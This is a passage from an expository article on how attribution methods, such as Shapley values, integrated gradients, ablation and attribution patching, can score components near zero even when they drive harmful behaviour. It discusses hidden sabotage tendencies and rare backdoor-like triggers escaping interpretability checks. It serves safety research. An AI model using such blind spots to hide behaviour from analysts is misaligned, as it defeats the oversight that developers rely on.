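# When averaged attributions hide components that matter for dangerous behavior

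## How a component that matters can score zero

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many small parts, whose behavior comes from training rather than a programmer's design. Attribution methods give each part a number, its attribution score, which estimates how much the part contributed to a given output. Researchers use these scores to trace how a model reaches an answer, to shrink models by removing parts, and to decide which parts to study more closely.

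Most components score close to zero. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier in which filters play roughly the role of neurons. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters did not change accuracy. Language models show a similar pattern. In one set of measurements in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the middle half of all scores lay within 0.0003 of zero, while the largest reached about 1.2. When scores are this uneven, it is natural to study only the top few components.

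Safety work depends heavily on that step. Suppose a developer wants to argue that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage code, and analysts have examined every high-scoring component and found nothing alarming. The argument then depends on the unexamined components, about which analysts know only that their scores are near zero. But an attribution score is an average over inputs, over combinations of other components, or along a path from some reference point, so it can be small even when some of its terms are large. Opposite effects cancel, and a rare effect shrinks when it is averaged with the many cases where there is no effect. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in trained models, but an example with two components is enough to show that it is mathematically possible.

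### Components, contexts and coalitions

A component is any part of a network that an analyst scores as a unit. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the usual components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers or their individual neurons, which process the information at each position. Analysts also score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that, according to the analyst, carries out a task, with the rest of the network unimportant to it.

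A context is the input, and the position within it, where we measure a component's effect. The same head can push towards an answer in one context and away from it in another. A coalition is a set of components that stay active while the analyst removes or replaces all the others. The term comes from game theory, where players cooperate and then divide their winnings. The value v(S) is the network's output, or another chosen measure of its behavior, when only the components in coalition S are active. The marginal contribution of component i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins.

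Most coalitions are artificial, because a network ordinarily runs with every component switched on. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of their many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. *SHAPE* (2026), a paper on pruning experts, points out that such a model already runs on coalitions in normal use.

### Taking a component away

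Researchers can make a component inactive in several ways. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the common ones in one notation. Let A(x) be a component's value on input x, and let X′ be an input drawn at random from a dataset. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over the dataset, E[A(X′)], and resample ablation replaces it with A(X′). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since nothing makes an activation of zero special.

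The analyst then has to compare outputs with and without the component. One option is to average the signed change across inputs. Li and Janson instead use a loss gap, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. If the loss can never be negative, as with KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), a change in either direction adds to the score. A common variant measures the loss against the correct answers, so ablation can lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, and these changes offset each other in the average.

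Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. The replacement value deletes information that the component carried, as intended, but it may also insert false information. The rest of the network then behaves as if it had received a different input, or enters a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the component with the constant that increases the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant produced a loss gap one third the size of the mean-ablation gap and about one ninth the size of the zero-ablation gap. The size of an ablation score therefore depends heavily on the replacement value.

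Activation patching is a more targeted kind of replacement, which uses the component's activation on a second, chosen input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the analyst runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the text names. A component that carries only the information that the text is in English has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes little.

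Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, and tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior. Denoising puts an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behavior. Both results apply to the prompts the analyst chose, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that they are not evidence about the model's behavior on other prompt distributions.

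### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Ablation and patching, in their usual form, change one component and leave the rest of the network alone. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, takes every coalition into account. For a set N of n components, the score of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

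where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The weights look forbidding but have a simple reading, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) spell out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Switch the components on one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of i is the expected change in output at the moment when i comes on.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, applied the formula inside single attention heads. The players were a head's three channels of information, its queries, keys and values. Channels in the coalition kept their activations from a clean prompt, and the others took theirs from a contrasting prompt. Eight configurations per head cover every coalition. The weights are 1/3 for a channel joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the other channels alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

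Running eight configurations takes little compute. A network with thousands of components has far too many coalitions to run, so analysts sample random orders and average the results. Ghorbani and Zou, who used mean ablation to make neurons inactive, added two shortcuts. Their procedure stops sampling a neuron once it is clearly inside or outside the top group. It also counts contributions to very small coalitions as zero, on the grounds that a network with most of its parts missing hardly performs at all. Both shortcuts make sense for finding the hundred most important filters, and in a check on a smaller network the ranking stayed very close to the one from fuller sampling. But they direct effort away from the low scores, which a safety argument would rely on.

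Integrated gradients uses a path where the Shapley value uses coalitions. The gradient of an output with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the output changes as that quantity changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline x′ to stand for absence, such as an all-black image, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, adding up the gradient on the way:

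IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defined integrated gradients for input features, and later work applies the same formula to activations inside the network. The method integrates gradients along a path from a baseline to the input because the gradient at the input alone can miss an obvious dependence. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Integrating from x = 0 to x = 2 includes the rise and gives x the full credit of 1.

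Both methods satisfy completeness (called efficiency in game theory), which means that the scores of all components add up to the network's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. So if a harmful output occurs on neither the baseline nor the input under study, the scores must add up to zero, whatever the network does in between.

### The dummy axiom and its converse

A component that never changes anything ought to score zero. The Shapley value meets this requirement, known as the dummy or null player axiom. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ = 0. Integrated gradients similarly assigns zero to a variable if the network's function does not depend on it.

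The axiom does not guarantee the converse, that a component with a score of zero never changes anything. *Null importance* (2026) describes the axiom as "uni-directional". Analysts would often like the converse to hold, and people do infer it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points to a clinical trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival measure.

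A counterexample needs only two components. Let a and b each take the value 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), and let the output be

f(a,b) = a + b − 2ab.

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two components is active and 0 otherwise, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). If an output of 1 is a harmful action, both components matter, because either one alone triggers the harm and each one blocks the harm that the other would cause.

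We first compute the Shapley values, with (0,0) as the baseline and (1,1) as the input. If a joins the empty coalition, the output goes from f(0,0) = 0 to f(1,0) = 1, a contribution of +1. If a joins a coalition that already contains b, the output goes from f(0,1) = 1 to f(1,1) = 0, a contribution of −1. With two players, each case has weight 1/2, so φₐ = ½(1) + ½(−1) = 0. The function is symmetric in a and b, so b also scores zero.

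Integrated gradients also gives zero. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − 2b. On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) both variables equal α, so the score of a is ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 1 − 1 = 0. The gradient falls steadily from +1 to −1 along the path, so its positive and negative halves cancel. By symmetry, b also scores zero.

Mean ablation needs a dataset, so let a and b be independent across inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Replacing a with its mean, ½, gives f(½,b) = ½ + b − b = ½, whatever b is. The full model's output is always 0 or 1, so ablating a changes every output by ½. It raises the output on harmless inputs and lowers it on harmful ones. The two kinds of input are equally common, so the average signed change is zero. Zero ablation and resample ablation also have a signed average of zero here. A loss gap does detect the effect of ablating a, because the squared change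 is ¼ on every input and therefore averages to ¼.

Ghorbani and Zou describe a pair much like this one when they explain the appeal of Shapley values. They imagine two neurons that improve performance if both are present or both are absent, and harm it if only one is present. They note that the formula covers all of these settings, but it also adds each neuron's effects across them. If the network performs equally well with both neurons and with neither, both neurons score zero.

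A component that matters can also score zero without exact symmetry between two components. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study a classifier with three yes-or-no features and the rule (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃). The feature x₁ acts as a switch, so the output copies x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. They take the input (1,1,1) and define v(S) as the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary freely. Adding x₁ to the empty coalition leaves v at ½, and adding it to x₂ and x₃ together leaves v at 1. Adding it to x₂ alone raises v from ¾ to 1, while adding it to x₃ alone lowers v from ¾ to ½. This gain and loss are equal in size and carry equal weight, so x₁ scores exactly zero. Yet fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees the output, while fixing either one alone does not. A safety analyst would surely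 want to find a component that selects between two behaviors.

A relevant feature can score zero even when a model has many features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) builds classifiers in which this happens because each contribution the feature makes to one coalition of features is cancelled by an opposite contribution to another.

The converse holds if a component's marginal contributions never have opposite signs. Every weight in the Shapley formula is positive, so a total of zero then requires each contribution to be zero. Another option is to change v. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes corrected scores that, unlike the standard ones, are guaranteed to be zero if and only if the feature is logically irrelevant, meaning that no minimal set of features sufficient for the prediction contains it.

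Whether a component scores zero also depends on the baseline. If the input to the XOR pair stays at (1,1) but the baseline is (1,0), only b changes along the path. The output falls from 1 to 0, so b scores −1, where it scored zero before. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence with the product x₁x₂ at the input (1,1). From the baseline (0,0) each variable scores ½, and from (1,0) the scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines, but a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which baseline the analyst used.

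### A pair with the opposite blind spot

For the XOR pair, removing components from the full model one at a time, without averaging, reveals the effect that both averaging methods scored as zero. With both components active, the output is 0. Removing a raises it to f(0,1) = 1.

If the function is instead g(a,b) = a + b − ab, the output is 1 when either or both components are active. In this OR pair, each component can cause the harm by itself, and neither prevents the other from causing it. With both active, removing a leaves g(0,1) = 1, and removing b leaves g(1,0) = 1, so an analyst who removes one component at a time will conclude that neither has anything to do with the harm. The Shapley value does better, giving each component ½, because each contributes 1 to the empty coalition and 0 to the coalition that contains the other. Integrated gradients from (0,0) also gives each of them ½.

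The effect of removing a component from the full model is therefore a different quantity from its average contribution over coalitions, and a zero for one implies little about the other. *Null importance* draws this distinction for features in general and concludes that a Shapley value should not be used as a general test of whether leaving a feature out would matter.

The direction of patching matters for the same reason. Noising one member of an OR pair has no effect, because the other member still produces the output, but denoising either member restores it. In an AND pair, the output ab needs both components, so noising either one disrupts the output, but denoising only one does not restore it.

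Redundant components occur in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little while another head does the job. When an analyst disables that head, the backup heads take over. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The original head then appears to have about 30% of its true effect, which is seriously understated but usually still visible.

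In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such structures among the edges of GPT-2 small, using the same kind of prompt about Mary and John. They sorted edges into AND gates, OR gates and gates whose inputs add up, by comparing the circuits that noising and denoising found. For each receiving component, they removed one or two edges at random, thirty times, and measured the change in the model's output. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, while removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Almost all the edges into an OR gate came from components with the same function, as expected if they were backups for each other. The sorting is imperfect because an edge's label depends partly on how many edges each search keeps, so Chen and colleagues kept those numbers similar to limit the errors.

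Their analysis also applies to the methods analysts use to find circuits, most of which rely on noising. A greedy search tests edges in turn and discards the ones that seem not to matter, so it will discard members of an OR gate until only one is left. Which one is left depends on the order of the search. Faster methods that estimate the effect of noising from a gradient find none of the members. In the OR pair, for example, the gradient of g with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when both components are active.

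### Sign cancellation, dilution and redundancy

Three different things can therefore produce a misleading zero, and they call for different remedies.

Sign cancellation means that positive and negative effects add up to nearly zero. The sum may run over coalitions, as in the Shapley values of the XOR pair, or over contexts, as in the signed average for mean ablation. Positions within a text also count as contexts. Many methods give each edge one score for all positions together, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found in five language models that a minority of the effect cancelled in that sum. Effects can also cancel within a large component. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task. If an analyst scores a whole layer as one component, the effects of a harmful head and a helpful head in that layer can cancel. Taking absolute values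 before averaging prevents cancellation over contexts. For coalitions, analysts can use interaction indices, which score the joint effect of a set of components beyond the separate effects of its members.

Averaging can also dilute a large effect that occurs on very few prompts, even when no opposing effects cancel it. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score of a harmful output on 1 prompt in 100,000 and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 10/100,000 = 0.0001. Another component adds 0.01 on every prompt, which is too little to matter on any of them. Its average effect is 0.01, a hundred times as large, so a ranking by average effect puts it far ahead. Averaging absolute values gives the same result, because none of the effects are negative.

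Sampling makes dilution worse. If an analyst draws 1,000 prompts at random, there is only about a 1% chance that the sample includes a prompt of the rare kind, so the measured effect will nearly always be exactly zero. For a 95% chance of including one, the analyst would need about 300,000 prompts.

In the extreme case, the average gives no weight to the contexts that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Along the straight line between them, x₂ is three times x₁, so the minimum is always x₁. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none, although lowering x₂ below 1 would change the output. The Shapley value gives each ½.

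Averaging over coalitions can similarly shrink a component's score. If a harmful output requires 100 components acting together, each makes a difference only when the other 99 are active, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/100. Yet removing any one of them from the full model would stop the harm.

Redundancy means that removing a component has little effect because another component does the same job. The effect appears only when the analyst removes the other component as well. This can happen without any cancellation, and even when the behavior is common. Removing components in groups would reveal the effect, but the number of groups grows quickly. With 1,000 components, there are 499,500 pairs and far more triples. The Shapley value gives credit to both components in a redundant pair, but each component's share shrinks as the number of copies grows, so 100 interchangeable components would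 get 1/100 of the credit each.

Sorted by method, the blind spots look like this:

| Method | Sign cancellation | Dilution | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, signed average over prompts | Misses it, over coalitions and over contexts | Misses it | Finds it, but splits the credit among the copies |
| Integrated gradients, signed average over prompts | Misses it, along the path and over contexts | Misses it | Finds it if every copy is off at the baseline |
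| Mean ablation, signed average over prompts | Misses it over contexts | Misses it | Misses it |
| Mean ablation, average loss gap | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Noising one component on one prompt | Finds it | Finds it only if the prompt is one of the rare ones | Misses it |

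## The case for trusting low average scores

Researchers routinely rank language model components by average effect, even though every method in the table can miss components that matter. They do this largely because nobody can study every component, most components do very little on any particular task, and an analyst who knows how a score goes wrong can check for it. On this view, a low average score that passes the right checks is good evidence that a component hardly matters for the behavior under study.

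### Why analysts rank and discard

Before researchers ranked components to understand networks, they ranked them for pruning, which deletes the parts of a trained network that seem to contribute least. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig pruned attention heads using scores close to those that interpretability researchers use now. Pruning also tests the ranking, because if the smaller network still does well on the test data, it did not need the deleted parts for that data.

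In interpretability, the main reason to rank components is that there are so many of them. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each position in the text as a separate component, which gives the language model Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, and all of these runs have to be repeated for each new prompt. Case studies of complex behaviors have tended to find that a small part of the network drives them, so nearly all of those runs would measure effects close to zero.

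A fast attribution score can be wrong in two ways. It can be high for a component that does nothing, which the analyst finds out by patching the component. Kramár and colleagues include this step in their procedure and call it verification. They go down the ranking and measure the real effect of each top component. The score can also be low for a component that has a large effect. Verification never reaches these false negatives, so the case for trusting low scores depends on how many there are and how large their effects can be.

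### Attribution patching and two ways it fails

Kramár and colleagues start from activation patching in the noising direction. For a clean prompt and a contrasting one, the effect of component n is

I(n) = L(clean run with n's activation from the contrasting prompt) − L(clean run),

where L is the negative log probability of the correct next token. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates this effect from a gradient:

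Î(n) = [n(contrasting) − n(clean)] · ∂L/∂n.

One backward pass on the clean run gives the gradient for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass replace millions or billions of runs. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the patched one. Kramár and colleagues found two situations where this assumption causes the estimate to miss large effects.

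One is saturation. An attention head distributes its attention over earlier positions with a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1. When one position has nearly all the weight, small changes in its raw score barely change the weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the raw score is 6 units above the point where the weight would be one half, and the patch lowers it by 8 units. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a drop of only 0.02, less than a fortieth of the actual change.

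The remedy is to calculate this step exactly. For each query and key (the two vectors whose match sets the raw score), Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights that the patch would produce, and use the gradient only for what happens after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries, the correction removed most of the false negatives among attention components in Pythia-12B, the largest model they tested.

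The other problem is that effects can cancel within a single prompt. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can have opposite signs. When they nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

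GradDrop, the remedy for this, repeats the gradient calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Suppose the network in the example has 36 layers and one of them carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average to about 0.03. This is still too low, but it is thirty times the original estimate and may move the component into the part of the ranking that the analyst verifies. AtP\* is attribution patching with both remedies.

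To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected among the neurons of Pythia-12B. A ratio far above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct one; in the example above it is 10. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its ratio was 0 and cancellation of a direct effect cannot explain it, although indirect effects may have cancelled each other. Such cancellation occurs, but three neurons on one prompt pair are too few to show how common it is.

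### The tests on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching (AtP) on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many model runs each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects, compared with an ideal searcher who already knew the right order. The alternatives included patching components in random order, patching them in blocks and searching the blocks with large effects, and patching random subsets. AtP did better than all of them, and AtP\* did better still at finding the last few components. The remaining false negatives mattered much less when the target was 90% of the important components instead of all of them, because they were a small minority.

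The methods also worked on prompts that were not closely matched. Most of the prompt pairs differed in one controlled respect, such as Barcelona and Spain versus Beijing and China, which might suit a linear approximation. The methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated snippets of web text.

Averaging can also correct some scores that are too low. GradDrop helped less on two larger sets of prompt pairs than it had on single pairs. One set had 120 pairs about who gave a drink to whom, and the other had 100 pairs where the model had to choose between "a" and "an". The cancellation that GradDrop corrects tends to depend on the particular prompt, so a component that scores too low on one pair usually gets a better score on others. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain AtP when the analyst has a distribution of prompts.

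The tests measured whether the ranking was right, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. They also used noising. With denoising, AtP\* did notably worse on the prompts about giving a drink, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Absolute values inside the average

Averaging over prompts adds sign cancellation between prompts. Kramár and colleagues deal with this by taking the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimate before they average. They did so because they had found that effects frequently cancel across prompts. Their measure for this is the cancellation ratio

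1 − |Σ I(n)| / Σ |I(n)|,

where both sums run over prompt pairs. It is 0 if all of a component's effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. With an effect of +3 on 90 pairs and −3 on 30, the signed sum is 180 and the absolute sum is 360, so the ratio is 0.5. A signed average would show half of this component's typical effect. They computed the ratio for models of several sizes on the 120 pairs about giving a drink, but did not measure how many false negatives the absolute values prevent.

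The precaution applies to their AtP scores but not to their definition of a component's true effect, which is the absolute value of its average effect, |E[I(n)]|. A component that changes the loss by +3 on half the pairs and −3 on the other half has an AtP score of about 3, which puts it near the top of the ranking, but its true effect by this definition is zero. An analyst who followed the definition during verification would discard it as a false alarm. Anyone who uses the method to search for dangerous components should therefore average absolute values in the verification step too.

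### A bound on what the ranking missed

Even AtP\* can have false negatives, so Kramár and colleagues add a diagnostic that bounds how large they can be. The analyst draws a random set of components, including each one with a small probability (1% or 3% in the experiments), patches the whole set on a random prompt pair and records the change in loss. After many draws, the analyst estimates each component's own effect as the difference between the average change for sets that contained it and the average for sets that did not. Since each run provides data on all components, the compute required does not grow with the number of components as it does in ordinary patching.

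A statistical test then turns these estimates into a bound. For a threshold θ, the null hypothesis is that at least one component outside the verified group has an average effect of θ or more. Rejecting this means ruling out such an effect for every one of those components, so the result depends on the component for which the evidence against it is weakest. The bound is the smallest θ that the test can rule out at the chosen confidence level. In one trial, the top 1,024 had left out a component with a sizeable effect, and the bound settled on that component's effect reasonably early. In another, over a distribution of prompts with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. On distributions, the diagnostic also took far less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

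This is the best form of the case for trusting low scores because it lets an analyst state, with, say, 99% confidence, that no component outside the verified group changes the loss by more than θ on average. A developer could use that bound in a safety argument, whereas a list of low scores comes with no guarantee.

The guarantee is conditional, because the difference between the two averages equals the component's own effect only if effects are additive, meaning that patching a set of components changes the loss by the sum of their individual effects. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the estimate is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. The XOR and OR pairs from the previous section show when this matters, if both components are active in the clean run and inactive on the contrasting prompt. In the XOR pair, patching one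 component raises the output from 0 to 1, and patching both leaves it at 0. With p = 0.01, the expected estimate for each is 1 − 2p = 0.98, so the diagnostic finds both. In the OR pair, patching one does nothing and patching both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the expected estimate for each is −p = −0.01. With three interchangeable components, it shrinks to −p² = −0.0001. A larger p would reveal more of this redundancy, but in the experiments larger values consistently gave worse estimates overall.

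The bound also limits only a component's average effect over the chosen prompts, with signs included, so a component can pass if its effects cancel across prompts or occur rarely. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that some components have a real and significant effect on only one clean prompt, for example because they respond to a particular name, and they observed this in a few instances. Averaging dilutes such effects, and they say that whether this is acceptable depends "on the goal of the practitioner". It is acceptable for someone who wants to know how a model usually handles names, but not for someone looking for a hidden trigger, because a component that responds to one name is what they are trying to find.

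Rare effects also make the statistical test less reliable. The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, which was mostly true when Kramár and colleagues inspected them. But a component that has a large effect on a few prompts and none on the rest has a very skewed distribution, and a sample that contains none of those few prompts won't show the skew.

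### From scores to circuits

Circuit discovery relies on low scores even more heavily, because anything that scores low is left out of the explanation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the gradient estimate to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Their method, edge attribution patching, averages each edge's absolute score over prompt pairs and keeps the top k edges as the circuit. They compared it with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests edges by real patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching recovered those circuits better on two of the tasks and on average, with far less computation. On the prompts about giving a drink, only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 in absolute value.

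The scores were much less accurate than this success suggests. On the task with the smallest model, completing the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching and found a weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Evidently, scores can separate a known circuit from the rest of the model and still be poor measures of what individual edges do. Syed and colleagues also point out that the comparison with known circuits is affected by the human analysts' mistakes. If the analysts overlooked an edge, a method that gives it a low score is counted as correct.

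The choice of output measure can make every score zero. This happens with the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original model's. Before any patch, this divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives every edge a score of 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task-specific measures.

A later version, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this helps where the loss is flat around the clean input. Researchers now use EAP-IG on safety-relevant behavior. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses it to study refusals. Its scores are still averages over prompts, and the basic method, as described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also sums over token positions, so effects at different positions can cancel.

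### Better estimates of the same average

Work from 2026 has made the gradient estimates considerably more accurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. They found that the curvature of the whole network, the rate at which its gradient changes, was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Methods that correct only the nearest nonlinear step, as AtP\* does for attention, therefore leave much of the error.

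Their own correction adds a term for the whole network's curvature, and a version that takes more compute adds it in several small steps. On GPT-2 small, with the familiar prompts about two names, the stepwise version reduced the error on the five most important components from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which understates its effect by a factor of 4.4. An analyst who kept only the top twenty heads by attribution patching would have missed it. The correction moves it up to 12th.

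Zhang and Wang also provide a warning signal, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. This ratio was 1.32 for the misplaced head, far above their recommended threshold of 0.3. It flagged bad estimates very well except among the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, so it is most reliable where a safety analyst needs it. The ratio is undefined when the estimate is exactly zero, and Zhang and Wang advise bounding the absolute error instead.

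Averaging over many prompts removes random errors in individual estimates, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error often has the same sign from prompt to prompt, so it survives in the average. This qualifies the finding by Kramár and colleagues that averaging helped with GradDrop. Because the error is consistent, a few exact measurements are enough to estimate a component's typical error and subtract it. On factual recall, this correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. On another task it increased the error for one model by 52%, probably because the measurements came mainly from components with large estimates. The same choice limits how well the method can correct low scores. On factual recall, Zhang and colleagues had measurements for only 13% to 18% of the attention heads, and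 the rest, mostly low-scoring ones, kept their uncorrected averages.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn the ranking by training. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each step, the procedure draws a prompt pair and a random number k, keeps the activations of roughly the k highest-scoring components, and moves the other components' activations towards their values on the contrasting prompt. It then adjusts all the scores so that the network keeps more of its original behavior. Because k changes at every step, one training run produces a ranking that works for both small and large circuits.

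This improves on scoring components one at a time. The training runs remove many components together, so a component gets credit for what it does when others are missing, as in the Shapley value. At the time of publication, the method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard test of circuit discovery, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to the method, because its scores need not add up to a fixed total.

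The most encouraging result for safety comes from a variant that ranks weights instead of activations. To find which weight changes make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, Arora and colleagues trained the ranking on such requests, with a second model scoring the answers. Restoring only 1% of the weights to their values before instruction training raised the model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. An average can therefore locate a small set of weights behind a safety-relevant behavior if it is taken over prompts where that behavior is relevant. The analyst must already know the behavior and have such prompts, which is easy for refusal but hard for a tendency that nobody has seen yet.

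A score of zero from this method has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged and only the order counts. A low score also doesn't mean that a component is inactive. The benchmark score is roughly the fraction of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when only the top components keep their activations, averaged over circuit sizes. A circuit that exactly reproduced the full model at every size would score about 1. To reach 5.6, the reduced networks must prefer the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so some of the components they leave out were pushing against it. If the output were harmful, those components would be holding it back.

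The training objective is still an average, the expected loss over prompts and values of k, so it dilutes rare effects too. When components are redundant, keeping one of them preserves the behavior, so ranking the second one high does little to reduce the loss.

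## The case that a zero score shows nothing

The clinical trial study mentioned earlier, by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2021. They wanted to know how each eligibility criterion affected a cancer trial's hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients. They concluded, in a passage that Bilodeau and colleagues quote, that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio". If that were right, researchers could drop those criteria without changing the trial's result.

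The conclusion does not follow from the scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither of two criteria applied, 0.75 with only A, 0.70 with only B, and 0.75 with both. Adding A lowers the ratio by 0.05 if B is absent and raises it by 0.05 if B is already applied, so A's Shapley value is zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.70. Nothing suggests that the real criteria behaved like this, but a Shapley value near zero cannot rule it out.

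Critics of these scores think that a zero from a Shapley-type method or from integrated gradients is no evidence that the output does not depend on the feature, unless the analyst knows something more about the model. Their results concern input features, such as image pixels or table columns, so applying them to components inside a network requires a further argument.

### A theorem about complete and linear scores

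The most general result comes from Bilodeau and colleagues. In their framework, a score depends on a model f, an input x and a baseline distribution μ, which may be the training data or a single reference input. The result covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. The first is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from μ. The second is linearity, which applies to models whose features do not interact. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), feature j must get the score it would get if f_j were the whole model. Integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values meet both conditions.

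For a model without interactions, the two conditions leave no freedom. The score of feature j has to be

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

Now suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value. The user has two candidate answers, say "flat" and "rising", and chooses between them by looking at the scores. Specificity is the probability of answering "flat" when the model is flat near x, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "rising" when it rises there. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all models that fit the description. They prove that for every rule the user might follow,

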